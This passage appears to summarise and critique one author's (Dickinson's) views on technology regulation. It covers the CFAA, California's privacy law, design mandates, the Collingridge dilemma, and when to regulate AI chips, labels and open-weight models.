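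The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s, covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Once most offices had computers, that phrase could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a number-plate database for private reasons. Dickinson's example of industry influence is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to head off a ballot measure and relied partly on lobbyists' wording. Large companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones.

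Neither law is a design mandate, and actual design mandates only partly support Dickinson. The Audio Home Recording Act aged badly, but Congress repealed the seat-belt interlock quickly, and CALEA, which leaves the design to carriers, has adapted to new networks. Dickinson also thinks flexible standards suit changing technology better than precise rules. The claim about protecting large companies fits the printer laws better than the federal shutdown bill, whose thresholds exempt small developers.

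General law is also limited, because a court usually acts after somebody has suffered harm, and the victim needs a defendant who can pay. A lawsuit may work against Anthropic or a car maker, but not against an anonymous person who altered an open-weight model.

Waiting can also entrench a harmful design. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is clear, change is expensive. If the law on refrigerator doors had come later, for example, more of the dangerous latches would have been in use. Similarly, the later a law required licensing circuits in chips, the more chips would already have been sold without them.

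The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake would be easy to correct, or where an early law might lock in poor technology. Labels are a good example, because marking methods are still changing. The case is weakest where delay allows something irreversible, such as the release of an open-weight model with a dangerous capability. For chips, O'Gara and colleagues suggest developing the controls now so that governments can decide later whether to use them. That would keep the option open at a modest cost, but it might also make it easier for a future government to switch the controls on without much debate.
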